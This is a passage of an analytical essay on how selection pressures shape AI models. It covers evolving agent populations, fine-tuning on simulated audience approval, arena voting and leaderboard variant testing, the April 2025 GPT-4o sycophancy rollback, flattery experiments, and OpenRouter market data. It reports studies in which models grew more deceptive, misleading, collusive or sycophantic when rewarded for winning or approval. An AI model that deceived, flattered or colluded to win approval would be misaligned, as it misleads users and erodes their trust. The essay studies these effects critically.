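If Claude tends to add advice such as "show your working" when it rewrites prompts, accuracy will rise over the rounds even if accurate agents have no advantage. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a third set of populations without payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. This makes the selection term in the Price equation zero on average, so any change comes from transmission or chance.

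Accuracy in the neutral condition still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was statistically significant before correction for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.039, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) but not after it (p = 0.117, above the conventional limit of 0.05). A non-significant result from ten runs is weak evidence that there was no real effect, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out a bias in the rewriting.

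Some of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market may therefore have come from Claude's editing habits. Subtracting the neutral condition's 29 points would probably remove too much, because the neutral populations replaced agents almost three times as often and so were rewritten more. The final difference in accuracy (94% against 67%) was significant (p = 0.041), but the difference in token use (443 against 383) was not, so the experiment is not evidence that selection made answers in the accuracy market longer.

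The evidence from the token market is much stronger, because any bias in the rewriting was towards longer and more accurate answers, and selection overcame it.

The neutral runs also show that many lineages can die out without selection. Random removal alone eliminated about 13 of the 20 founding lineages, which gives a baseline for judging the losses in the token market. The market replaced agents at the same rate but lost far more lineages. In eight of its ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder.

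Drift can also be predicted mathematically. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) trained successive language models on text that included their predecessors' output, starting from *The Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*. A prediction based only on random sampling, with no adjustable parameters, closely matched how simple word-sequence models lost rare variants over the generations. A pretrained neural network lost more than predicted at the first copy and less afterwards. Model lineages can therefore lose knowledge steadily even when no one selects against it.

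### Training models on an audience's approval

The arithmetic agents all kept the same weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead changed the weights of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote competing pairs of sales pitches for an electronics product, campaign statements for a candidate, or social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated people who chose between the two messages in each pair, and El and Zou fine-tuned each model on its winning messages. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

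The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new products, candidates and stories. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback, with the gain measured in percentage points above an even 50% of contests:

| Task and model | Gain in approval | False or misleading content | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
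| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging unsafe behaviour 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, where it became more popular while spreading less disinformation.

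El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the underlying rates. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, but 95% of its posts still passed the check. Its misleading sales pitches rose by 39.6%, from about 9 to about 13 among 1,024 products. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation that came from a different model, Qwen.

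El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and other demographic facts instead of short biographies. Training on approval again increased approval, populism and misrepresentation, the last two by 19% and 18% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, so the effect on these two harms depended on the audience.

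Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, choosing Llama's trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). However, they judged only the descriptions and had not bought the products. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product information. A customer who received a case made of something else could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise fabrication in ways that their simulated audience could not.

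El and Zou's experiment has no equivalent of the neutral condition. Fine-tuning another copy of each model on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from fine-tuning itself. Selection also took place among messages during training, and no model lost customers to another. The experiment is therefore best read as an example of what a developer may get if it trains for approval, whether or not competition forces it to.

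### Cooperation over generations

In an earlier experiment, described in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game in which one player chooses how much of its resources to give up and another receives twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each player does better by keeping its own resources. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

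The agents' average resources grew over the generations when they ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did not grow reliably on Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined slightly on GPT-4o. Even with Claude, only three of the five runs became cooperative. In those three, the agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This small initial difference may have decided the outcome, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

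Vallinder and Hughes did not run a control in which survival was random. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Claude may simply write more generous strategies when asked to revise one, in which case cooperation could increase even with random survival, as Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge. Their agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could plan for selection.

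More recent models still differ by developer. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four of them in an evolutionary version of the prisoner's dilemma and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The outcome correlated most strongly with which company supplied the model.

These games matched agents in pairs. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups and let models compete directly. Each of 512 simulated users had one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The model wrote a strategy that then played for the user. After each generation, users compared their earnings with a random peer's and were somewhat more likely to copy the peer's model and instruction if the peer had earned more.

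The simulation covered three situations: paying for something everyone shares, averting a disaster, which requires at least half the group to pay, and harvesting a resource that can run out. The table shows the share of users with the collective instruction after 2,000 generations, and the group's earnings on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Situation | Groups of 4: collective users; earnings | Groups of 64: collective users; earnings |
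|---|---|---|
| Shared good | 40%; 65% | 11%; 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18%; 57% | 9%; 23% |
| Shared resource | 56%; 91% | 19%; 15% |

Part of the reason is that contributors get back less in larger groups. In the first situation, the program doubles each contribution and divides it among the whole group, so a user who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough that others imitate them.

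Random changes favoured neither instruction, so without an effect of earnings, drift should have left about half the users with the collective instruction on average. The shares with that instruction in groups of 64 were far below half. In groups of four, only the shared resource favoured the collective instruction, and only slightly.

A model's success also depended on the task. In groups of 64, GPT-5.4 Mini with the selfish instruction reached 80% of users when the task was to avert a disaster but 29% when it was to share a resource. Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty and switching costs, which would slow such changes in a real market. Their users could also see how much others earned, whereas real customers seldom know how well a rival's assistant is doing.

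### Adaptation without selection

Several papers describe agents as evolving when no agent replaces another. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts, reflected on one session and rewrote their own instructions. When nobody had mentioned deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after it revised its instructions, and the share of its turns with deceptive content rose from 64% to 78%. The paper calls one path "neutral", meaning only that the researchers did not steer the agent's reflections. This path is not a control for drift, because the agent was still trying to win.

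The experiment also does not establish that lying won the contracts. Gemini agents steered towards honesty won every contest. About 40% of their turns contained deceptive content, compared with 70% or more for unsteered Gemini agents, although the steered agents made more separate deceptive claims. Much of the improvement may have come from agents learning to write better bids.

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model repeatedly refined the guidance shared by two competing sellers, and the sellers learned to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often when the scenario put their economic survival at risk.

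Training a model not to respond to threats of bankruptcy might prevent the harm in *MemeEconomy*, but it would have made no difference in the arithmetic market, where the agents never knew they could go bankrupt.

### Prompts, prices and the missing developer

Pilgrim and colleagues demonstrated one set of conditions sufficient for AI agents to evolve. The direction of change was clear and repeatable. The speed is much less informative, because it depended on the fines, the population size and a rewriting instruction that they had adjusted in a pilot. They also used only one model and one kind of task.

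Prompts are unusually easy to evolve. Claude rewrote them in fluent English, and every agent in every round submitted an answer. Models with randomly altered weights are much more likely to fail. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, populations of tiny models that passed on mutated weights either died out, stopped mutating, or improved a little and then stalled. Developers avoid this problem by changing weights through training, as El and Zou did.

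A prompt is also easier to undo than a change to the weights. It can only draw out or suppress what a model already does, so Claude's weights still held the ability to multiply when the silent calculators got nine answers in ten wrong. An operator could have restored most of their accuracy by deleting a few sentences from the prompt. If a developer had instead trained the weights for short answers over many versions, recovering the lost ability might have required further training or a return to an older version.

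The payment rules matter at least as much. No real customer who noticed would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong 90% of the time. Suppose buyers in the token market had also fined agents 500 units for each error they caught. Based on the two markets' final averages, an agent that writes out its working uses 283 more tokens per question and makes 84 fewer errors per hundred questions than one that doesn't. It would earn more if buyers caught more than about two thirds of the errors, since 283 ÷ (0.84 × 500) is 0.67. Buyers could easily catch that many errors in arithmetic, but not in advice or reports.

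In other simulated markets, too, the rules can change the result. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), adding warrants, a form of seller's guarantee, to reputation scores reduced deception to nearly zero when sellers faced high platform fees or financial distress, but helped much less during a price war. In one of the markets in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), buyers took the cheapest offer they could see, and some of the competing firms cut their prices until they went bankrupt. How often this happened depended on which model ran the firms.

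In the arithmetic market, the rule for replacing agents worked like a developer that always tracks competition. A developer that wanted to override the token market could have kept an agent as accurate and wordy as those in the accuracy market, at a loss of 343 units a round, or tried charging more than 100 units for a correct answer, but the experiment allowed neither option.

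## Studies of what users reward when they choose between models

Researchers wrote the payment rule in the arithmetic market, but real users apply their own standards, often without putting them into words. Evidence about those standards comes from voting sites, a mistake that OpenAI described in detail, and experiments that varied how much chatbots agreed with people. Some traits that users reward make answers more useful, but there are others, especially flattery, that users might not defend if they thought about them.

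### From votes to a ranking

On a voting site, or arena, a user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and now goes by the name Arena. Counting each model's wins would be unfair to any model that happened to face strong opponents. Arenas therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every AI model a single rating. The gap between two ratings determines how often voters should prefer one model to the other:

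odds that A beats B = 10^(gap ÷ 400)

If A's rating is 100 points above B's, the odds of A beating B are 10^0.25, or about 1.78 to 1, so A should win 1.78 ÷ 2.78 = 64% of their contests. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

A program finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. These ratings can be used to rank two models that users never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, the method predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for trusting such predictions. The votes must be an unbiased sample, a chain of comparisons must connect all the models, and preferences must not form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

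A rating measures how often voters prefer a model's answers, not how much people use the model. But developers advertise their models' ranks and use them to choose between candidate versions, so the votes can influence which versions they release.

### Length, bold type and vocabulary

The French government runs an arena called Compar:IA. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its French-language votes on 116 models. They measured the formatting, length and language of each answer as it stood when the user voted, then estimated how each feature was associated with winning, controlling for which models wrote the answers.

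| Feature, when one answer has a standard deviation more of it | Change in odds of winning | Chance of winning if otherwise even |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 54% |
| Bold type | +11.0% | 53% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52% |
| Headings | +6.8% | 52% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50% |

Each effect is small, and the features tend to occur together, so the separate figures are approximate. The estimate for bold type was 20.4% before adjustment for length and language. Differences in length mattered much more between short answers than between long ones, which suggests that voters were partly rewarding completeness.

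Small effects can move a model many places in the rankings, because many models have similar ratings. Arenas can correct for presentation with "style control", which adds the differences in style between answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) explains that style control estimates what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all their features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

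Whoever runs the leaderboard therefore strongly influences which model appears to be winning. Compar:IA turns style control on by default, and so has Arena since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). It isn't clear that they should. If the preference for bold type were merely a bias, removing it should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation with that index was 0.72 before the formatting adjustment and 0.70 after it, a difference well within the margin of error. Better models may organise their answers better, in which case style control also removes some real differences in quality.

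Some of these preferences would probably survive reflection. Code blocks, which set program code apart from the text, were associated with winning when users asked for code and with losing when they asked for a piece of writing, as a sensible reader would want. There is less reason to think the preference for bold type would survive. In conversations where the user had sent only one message, one standard deviation more bold type raised the odds of winning by 15.8%, compared with 3.1% in longer conversations. The advantage of varied vocabulary was nearly the same in both. Perhaps people rely less on bold type once they have read more, but the users who continued may also have differed from those who stopped.

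### Picking the best of many variants

Developers decide which models voters can choose between. Singh and colleagues examined data on two million Chatbot Arena contests and found that a few companies could test many unreleased variants at once and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private variants on the main arena in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had ten between January and March.

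Testing more variants raises the best score even if they are all equally good. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other developers' models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the effect, but their figures for its size are inconsistent (about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another), so the real entries are better evidence.

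Each score for the identical copies had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so a developer that entered 27 identical copies could expect the best to score about 20 points above its true rating by luck alone. This advantage fades as new votes arrive, and LMArena, the company that ran the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias vanishes rapidly. Lambs bred from a flock's best-scoring parents fall back towards the average in the same way.

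Even after allowing for luck, the selected variant is one that voters prefer. The Decoder quotes LMArena's view that if testing "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That is a fair defence if voters' preferences are a good guide to what they need. But Singh and colleagues also found that a model can get better at winning votes while improving little on other tasks. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit elsewhere. Several of the researchers had entered models from their own company, Cohere, in the arena, so they had an interest in the outcome. However, their experiments are easy to check in principle, and LMArena's reply defended private testing rather than denying it.

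Llama 4 is the clearest case of a developer optimizing a model to win users' votes. In early April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. According to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because the Maverick they used, which was a different version, seemed worse than some models ranked below it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena described the arena entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena added the public version to the arena and changed its rules. Under the policy that Arena (2026) published in April, a developer must confirm in writing that a model it tests early is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

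People therefore could not download the version of Llama 4 that won the votes. Its success could promote the Llama 4 name, but it did not help spread that version's weights.

Heylighen describes a similar weakness in any stand-in for later selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, so taste stands in for natural selection. Arena votes similarly give a developer an early indication of which version customers would abandon. Such a proxy becomes less reliable once people optimize for it directly, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

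### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with signals from its own customers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

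Late in training, OpenAI grades a model's answers with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

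Before launch, OpenAI tested the candidate in three ways that bear on the decision:

- Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, the small group who tried it seemed to like it.
- Some of its expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

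The updated model had good test results, but a few people had unfavourable impressions of it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

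Users pressed the thumbs-up button on answers they liked, without trying to produce a more flattering model. OpenAI used millions of these reactions to train new weights. This was unconscious selection in Darwin's sense, although users selected answers rather than whole models. Users' approval in the A/B test then also influenced which version OpenAI released. A simulated audience had a comparable influence in El and Zou's experiment.

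The correction was closer to methodical selection. OpenAI withdrew a version that failed to meet its existing written standard, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. It also changed the criteria for future versions, much as a dairy breeder might add fertility to a selection index. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good.

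The rollback doesn't prove that OpenAI overrode its customers. User feedback was among the things the company monitored over the weekend, and it hasn't published enough to show how much the complaints mattered. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would still mean following users, but after they had had time to notice what was wrong. It also promised users a choice of several default personalities, which would let them make part of the selection themselves again.

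### Experiments with flattering chatbots

OpenAI's A/B test compared two versions that differed in many ways, whereas controlled experiments can change flattery alone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

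Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the supportive chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. It also left them 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

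Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many of them seem to have mistaken agreement for an independent opinion rather than knowingly preferred comfort to criticism. Their preference rested partly on this error, and they might well have dropped it if someone had pointed the error out. Tone did not explain the results. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and this had no significant overall effect on perceived quality, trust or the wish to return.

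*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment on political attitudes that had a similar outcome. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Participants also rated the agreeable answers higher and were more willing to use those chatbots again.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing what people say they want with what they choose. When 228 people rated the kinds of support they would value, they wanted understanding and validation far more from friends and family than from AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. Another 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6%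 chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

Most of those people chose a kind of support that the first group had mainly wanted from other humans. The difference could arise because the groups consisted of different people, or because people may discover that they like something by trying it. Still, it suggests that asking users what they want would produce different models from letting them pick a chatbot.

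Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. They also became less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and few people would trace it to a chatbot.

### Evidence that users do not want ever more flattery

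Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no sign that users consistently prefer the more flattering of two models. If they did, competition should make models steadily more sycophantic. In the study, 1,510 people made economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before some decisions, they talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in the choice they already favoured. Afterwards, they said whether they wanted the same chatbot again. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, one of these answers determined which chatbot they got, so participants had some reason to answer truthfully.

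About 65% of people wanted the same chatbot again. The extra flattery lowered this share by 1.5 percentage points, which was only marginally significant, and made people find the conversation slightly less useful and enjoyable. The underlying model had a larger effect. People wanted GPT-5.2 again 5.6 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o, seemingly mainly because they found it more useful.

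The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's first inclination. The other chatbot raised this to 77%. The experiments therefore tested different parts of the scale:

| Experiment | What people compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Support with criticism | They rated support higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattery with neutrality and challenge | 54.6% chose flattery |
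| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary flattery with extra flattery | They wanted the extra flattery slightly less |

These results are compatible if most people want a moderate amount of agreement. Selection by users would then make blunt models more flattering and fawning models less so, with the average settling in between. The subject probably matters too. People who have quarrelled with a friend may want reassurance more than people deciding how to split an investment.

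Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening questions to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, but sycophancy showed no upward trend after 2024. They suggest that companies have already matched what users like. The trend would also be flat if users wanted more flattery and developers had refused to supply it, as OpenAI pledged to do after April 2025. The model data alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but the participants' own choices favour the first.

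Ordinary flattery did not make the advice worse either. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who had started with opposite inclinations were closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and they made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. The extra flattery removed most of the convergence. In this setting, people preferred what was better for them, which is the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found for personal disputes.

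### Votes, return visits and payments

Voting takes little effort, and users do it after a few minutes of reading. Their votes measure first impressions well but are unreliable for anything that takes time to discover, such as an invented fact or bad advice about a marriage. Thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness.

Repeated use gives people time to notice mistakes. But Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to return, which is weaker evidence than whether they did, and participants in the three-week study could not switch. People also return for reasons other than quality, such as habit and attachment, which kept some users loyal to GPT-4o. Its users later campaigned to keep it.

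Having to pay should discourage people from making choices they don't much care about, but it doesn't prove that they have reflected, since people also pay for cigarettes. None of these experiments charged participants for a chatbot or included companies choosing a supplier, so they are weak evidence about the buyers who spend the most. There are reasons to expect those buyers to reward accuracy and reliability. A company that uses a model to check invoices can test it on old invoices with known answers, and it gains nothing from praise. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were also keener to consult AI on complex tasks and on tasks with a correct answer. But the person who signs the contract may rely on ratings from employees, who can be swayed by flattery.

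Votes and revenue also weight customers differently. Suppose 90 individuals each pay $20 a month and prefer a flattering model, while 10 companies each pay $400 and prefer an accurate one. The flattering model gets 90% of the votes but only 31% of the revenue. A developer that trained on votes would therefore produce a different model from one that followed revenue, even though both could truthfully claim to be giving the same customers what they wanted.

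A developer could get closer to users' considered preferences by asking them to rate advice again once they know how it turned out. A person who enjoyed hearing that a quarrel with a friend was entirely the friend's fault might rate that answer differently a month later, after losing the friend. Such ratings would be slower and more expensive to collect than immediate votes, and while the developer waited for them, a rival might already be training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

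## Market data on how quickly model versions lose ground

Sales records show which models people keep paying for, beyond the first impressions recorded in votes and trial conversations. The best public sales records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Its customers mostly build applications on these models. They pay the developer's posted price per token plus a small fee, and can switch models by changing one line of code.

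*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses this marketplace to measure how fast a version loses value as it ages. A version's weights don't wear out the way a machine does, so a model trained in 2024 still answers a question exactly as it did on its release day. If it loses customers, the cause must be a change outside the model.

OpenRouter publishes weekly rankings of the models its customers use. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the history of these rankings from 437 Internet Archive copies of OpenRouter's web pages, and used OpenRouter's own data feed for the most recent weeks. The data cover 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version's revenue is its tokens multiplied by its price, and its revenue share is that revenue divided by all paid revenue on the platform. The growth of this share is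 the version's relative fitness.

### How fast a share falls

Zhang and colleagues call a version "frontier" if its capability at launch puts it in the top tenth of the versions then on sale. They measure capability by combining scores from many benchmarks. Customers take a few weeks to adopt a new version, so the researchers measure its decline from the fourth week. The median frontier version then loses half its revenue share in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks, and 96% in a year.

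How quickly a model version loses ground depends on what customers use it for. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, and the table gives rates for six of them. The rates refer to a frontier version's share of tokens within each use.

| Use | Part of all classified tokens | Decline per week (log points) | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 0.081 | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 0.049 | 14 weeks |
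| Role-play | 10% | 0.024 | 29 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 0.037 | 19 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | 0.000 | None |
| Health | 0.8% | 0.018 | 38 weeks |

A decline of 0.081 log points means that the natural logarithm of the share falls by 0.081 each week. This multiplies the share by e^−0.081, or 0.922, so it loses about 8% of its remaining value each week. The half-life is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the weekly rate, which is 0.693 ÷ 0.081, or about 8.6 weeks.

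Programming makes up half the traffic, so the twelve-week figure mostly describes programmers. In translation, the average share of a frontier version rose from 1.6% in its second month to 3.0% around the end of its first year. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to customers still adopting it. The same version can therefore be spreading in one line of work while disappearing from another, and a single fitness figure does not show this.

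Zhang and colleagues studied 277 applications and found that older versions lost share entirely because applications moved their work to other versions. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest, so the decline did not come from those applications losing popularity.

### Who takes the lost share

On this platform, customers left versions that developers were still offering on nearly the same terms. Price increases and slower service can drive customers away, but neither happened much. Posted prices changed in only 3.5% of the weekly records, and adjusting for speed, delay, price and the number of companies hosting the model barely altered the rate of decline.

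It is harder to establish where the customers went, because strong rivals appeared so often that there are hardly any weeks without one for comparison. Over its life, a leading version faced between 48 and 74 releases of comparable or better rivals. Its share fell by 0.26 log points on average in the four weeks after such a release, compared with 0.24 in the few periods without one.

Zhang and colleagues therefore worked out which products gained. They took versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed, and assumed that the versions' own appeal had not changed since the week before. If these versions together lose 5% of their share in a week, the competition must have become about 5% more attractive. The method then divides that improvement among the products that gained.

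For frontier versions still on sale after a year, newer versions from rival developers took 84% of the lost share and the developer's own newer versions took 14%. Price changes on older versions accounted for almost nothing. If customers regard two versions from one developer as closer substitutes than two from different developers, the successors' part rises to about a third and the rivals' part is 79%. (The two add up to more than 100% because the calculation also gives the old version a partly offsetting gain.)

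The figure of four fifths is uncertain. It is an average over only 28 versions, with a margin of error from 63% to 112%, and it depends on the assumption about old versions. When Zhang and colleagues used versions at least a year old as the fixed point, the rivals' share of the loss dropped to 53%. Rivals probably took most of the loss.

The small effect found for price includes only changes in the prices of existing versions. When customers leave for a cheaper new version, the method counts the loss under newer rivals. Between 2024 and 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year because new versions offered more capability per dollar, not because developers cut the prices of old ones.

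The average also gives a version with 1% of the market the same weight as one with 80%. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter. Anthropic replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February, and within a month the older version's share had dropped by three quarters. Fradkin (2025) examined this release separately in *Demand for LLMs* and found that use of Claude 3.5 dropped as use of 3.7 rose, with no obvious change for DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama. This suggests that most of the customers Claude 3.5 lost moved to Anthropic's newer version.

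### Why an unchanged version loses share

Zhang and colleagues also have a formula for how fast the share of an unchanged version should fall. Suppose each buyer gives every version a score. The score is the version's capability multiplied by a number θ (theta), minus a penalty for its price, plus a random amount for how well it happens to suit that buyer. The buyer picks the version with the highest score. If the random amounts follow a certain standard distribution, this is what economists call the logit model of demand, and the shares come out as:

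share = *A* ÷ (sum of *A* over all versions)

Here *A* is a version's attractiveness, e^(θ × capability − price penalty). The number θ measures how sensitive buyers are to capability.

Now let the rivals improve while prices stay the same. A version can't improve after release, so a "rival" here means a developer that replaces its version with a better one. If a developer's capability rises by some amount, its attractiveness is multiplied by *G* = e^(θ × gain). Its new share is *A* × *G* divided by the new sum. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by the old sum gives:

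new share = old share × *G* ÷ average *G*

The average weights each *G* by its old share. This equation has the same form as the share equation, with growth in attractiveness in place of growth in tokens or revenue. The share equation can describe a month's changes but not predict them, because its growth factors are inputs. In the logit model, the growth factors are calculated from capability.

For a version that hasn't changed, *G* is 1, so its new share is its old share divided by the average. When the gains are small, *G* is about 1 + θ × gain. The unchanged version then contributes nothing to the rise in the average, and:

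proportional fall in share ≈ θ × (sum of each rival's share × its gain in capability)

The next table gives a worked example for one month with invented developers. It uses Zhang and colleagues' estimate of θ, 2.74 per standard deviation of capability.

| Developer | Old share | Gain in capability | *G* | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases nothing | 10% | 0 | 1 | 8.2% |
| Improves quickly | 50% | 0.10 | 1.315 | 54.1% |
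| Improves slowly | 40% | 0.05 | 1.147 | 37.7% |

The average *G* is 1.216, and 10% ÷ 1.216 is 8.2%. The short formula gives nearly the same answer, a fall of 2.74 × (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.19 log points. The slow improver also loses share, although its new version is better than its old one. Zhang and colleagues name the formula after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Zhang and Zhang had argued in an earlier theoretical paper, *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, that one company's innovation lowers the value of its rivals' existing models.

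On average, the formula fits the real figures well. The capability of the best models rose by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a typical frontier version had 1.6% of the market. The formula therefore predicts a decline of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 = 2.78 log points in the first year. The actual decline due to competing products was 2.56 log points.

The formula's predictions for single uses are less accurate. It predicts a decline of 0.059 log points a week in programming, where the measured rate is 0.081, and 0.032 in translation, where there was no decline. These predictions also use estimates of θ from data before May 2025, when OpenRouter's records listed every model in each use. Estimates from the whole period are lower and would predict less than half of the actual decline in programming. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to later tables that list only the fifty largest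 models in each use. That explanation is reasonable, but the good fit still depends on choosing the earlier data.

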